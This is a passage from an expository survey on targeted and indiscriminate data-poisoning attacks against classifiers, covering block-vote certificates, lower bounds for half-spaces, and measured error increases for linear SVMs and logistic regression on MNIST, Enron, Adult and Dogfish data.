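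The vote also certifies individual predictions. If 500 models vote for one label and 200 for the other, no adversary can change the result by altering fewer than 150 examples. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the label is right. *Robustly-Reliable Learners Under Poisoning Attacks* (2022) presents learners that guarantee correct labels for some predictions, if the adversary stays within a stated budget.

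Gao and colleagues had earlier used a similar vote to show that any class of rules learnable without an attack remains learnable under targeted poisoning, provided the number of altered examples grows more slowly than the data set. If the adversary can't see the learner's random choices, training on a small random subset is enough. For instance, if 100 examples in a million are altered, a random subset of 100 contains an altered one at most 1% of the time.

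They proved that, for any constant share α, however small, an adversary can drive the error of some learners close to 100%. The theorem is about half-spaces, rules that separate two labels with a flat boundary, and covers any learner whose error falls to zero with enough clean data. The adversary flips all the labels in a small region around the test input. The poisoned data then look exactly like clean data from a different distribution, which the learner can also learn. As its error on that distribution shrinks, the learner must predict the false label for nearly every input in the region.

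The block vote avoids this because its models never become that accurate. Each block has about 1/(7α) examples, however large the data set is. If the region holds a third of a share α of the data, about one block in 21 contains an example from it, so few of the models learn the false label. But the block vote's accuracy on clean data stops improving as the data set grows. A learner that keeps converging to the optimum learns the false label, because the Bayes-optimal classifier for the poisoned data also gives that label.

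### What the theorems imply for gradient descent

A lower bound that holds for every learner also holds for a neural network trained by gradient descent, but only on the distribution the proof constructs. Real data, such as spam or photographs, may be much easier to protect.

The hard distribution also depends on the learner, because a learner that ignored its training data and always gave one distribution's correct labels would never err on that distribution. So Hanneke and colleagues can't be right to state their lower limit for perfect rules as if one distribution were hard for every learner. Their proof picks the labels at random and shows that each learner does badly on at least one choice of labels. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that for each learner, one fixed distribution stays hard at infinitely many sample sizes, so collecting more data isn't a reliable fix.

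An upper limit, by contrast, holds for all the distributions its theorem allows, but only for the learner designed to achieve it. The 42αd guarantee, for example, doesn't apply to a network trained once on all the data.

Some theorems cover a whole family of learners. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) constructs a case in which an adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt misleads every learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors. The same kind of learner does well on a more favourable distribution. Gao and colleagues considered half-spaces through the centre of a sphere, with inputs spread evenly over its surface in d dimensions. With enough data, the adversary can change the learner's prediction on at most about 5α√d of the inputs. For d = 100 and α = 0.1%, that is 5%, while the worst-case formula 42αd gives 420%. These results don't cover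 logistic regression, because it minimises a different loss.

Gao and colleagues also attacked four kinds of model trained on real data: nearest neighbours, logistic regression, and two types of neural network. The models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be more vulnerable. The researchers suggest that models which memorise their data are easier to mislead at a chosen input. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two common ways to limit memorisation, didn't help.

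*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) computes upper and lower bounds on how many labels an attacker must change to alter a linear classifier's prediction for a chosen test input. These bounds apply to an actual data set instead of a worst-case one.

### Measured damage to linear classifiers

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, measured how much the effect of poisoning depends on the data set. Their attacks were indiscriminate, with one poisoned training set for all test inputs. They added 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones (α ≈ 2.9%) and trained linear support vector machines (SVMs) and logistic regression without defences. The table shows the best of four leading attacks, with increases in percentage points.

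| Data set | SVM, clean error | SVM, increase | Logistic regression, clean error | Logistic regression, increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 0.6% | 2.3 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 20.1% | 2.5 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 5.1% | 5.8 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 1.7% | 6.8 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 2.5% | 33.1 |
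| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 0.3% | 33.0 |

The two learners differ by at most 1.2 points on any data set, while results vary by about 30 points across data sets. The three MNIST tasks use the same kind of image and the same class of linear rules, so they have the same VC dimension d. A formula that contains only α and d therefore gives the same number for all three, yet poisoning does more than twice as much damage on the 4-or-9 task as on the other two.

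Clean error is a poor guide to a dataset's vulnerability. Filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the clean SVM's decision boundary, which makes the clean task almost perfectly solvable but doesn't reduce the damage from poisoning. Adult has a high clean error but is among the hardest datasets to poison.

Suya and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how far apart the two classes lie along the direction of the model's weights. They compare this distance with the spread within each class and with the range in which the attacker may place poisoned examples. For the SVMs, the distance is 6.9 times the spread for the digits 6 and 9 but 1.2 times for Enron. It is 24% of the permitted range for the digits and 1% for Enron.

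They proved that these quantities matter in a simplified model with one feature and two bell-shaped classes. The best attack places wrongly labeled examples at the two ends of the permitted range. If the poison is strong enough, it reverses the rule's direction, which raises the error from 2.3% to 97.7% when the class averages are four standard deviations apart. This reversal is harder when the classes are widely separated.

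For the real data sets, they claim only a correlation. They also tested a defence that removes outlying training examples, which narrows the attacker's range. On Enron, this defence reduced the poisoned SVM's error from 34.8% to 28.8%.

A targeted adversary could do more damage than these figures show. Someone who knew the test input could always reuse the indiscriminate attack, and could usually find a better one. A better indiscriminate attack may also exist, so the small increases on MNIST don't prove that those tasks are safe.

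Suya and colleagues also discuss the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which aims to predict targeted vulnerability from the data. If the most efficient learner needs k clean examples to classify a given test input correctly, a data set of N examples should tolerate a number of poisoned ones proportional to N/k. The block vote shows why this is plausible, since N examples can be split into N/k blocks of sufficient size and the adversary has to corrupt a fixed fraction of them. But k is usually unknown for real data.
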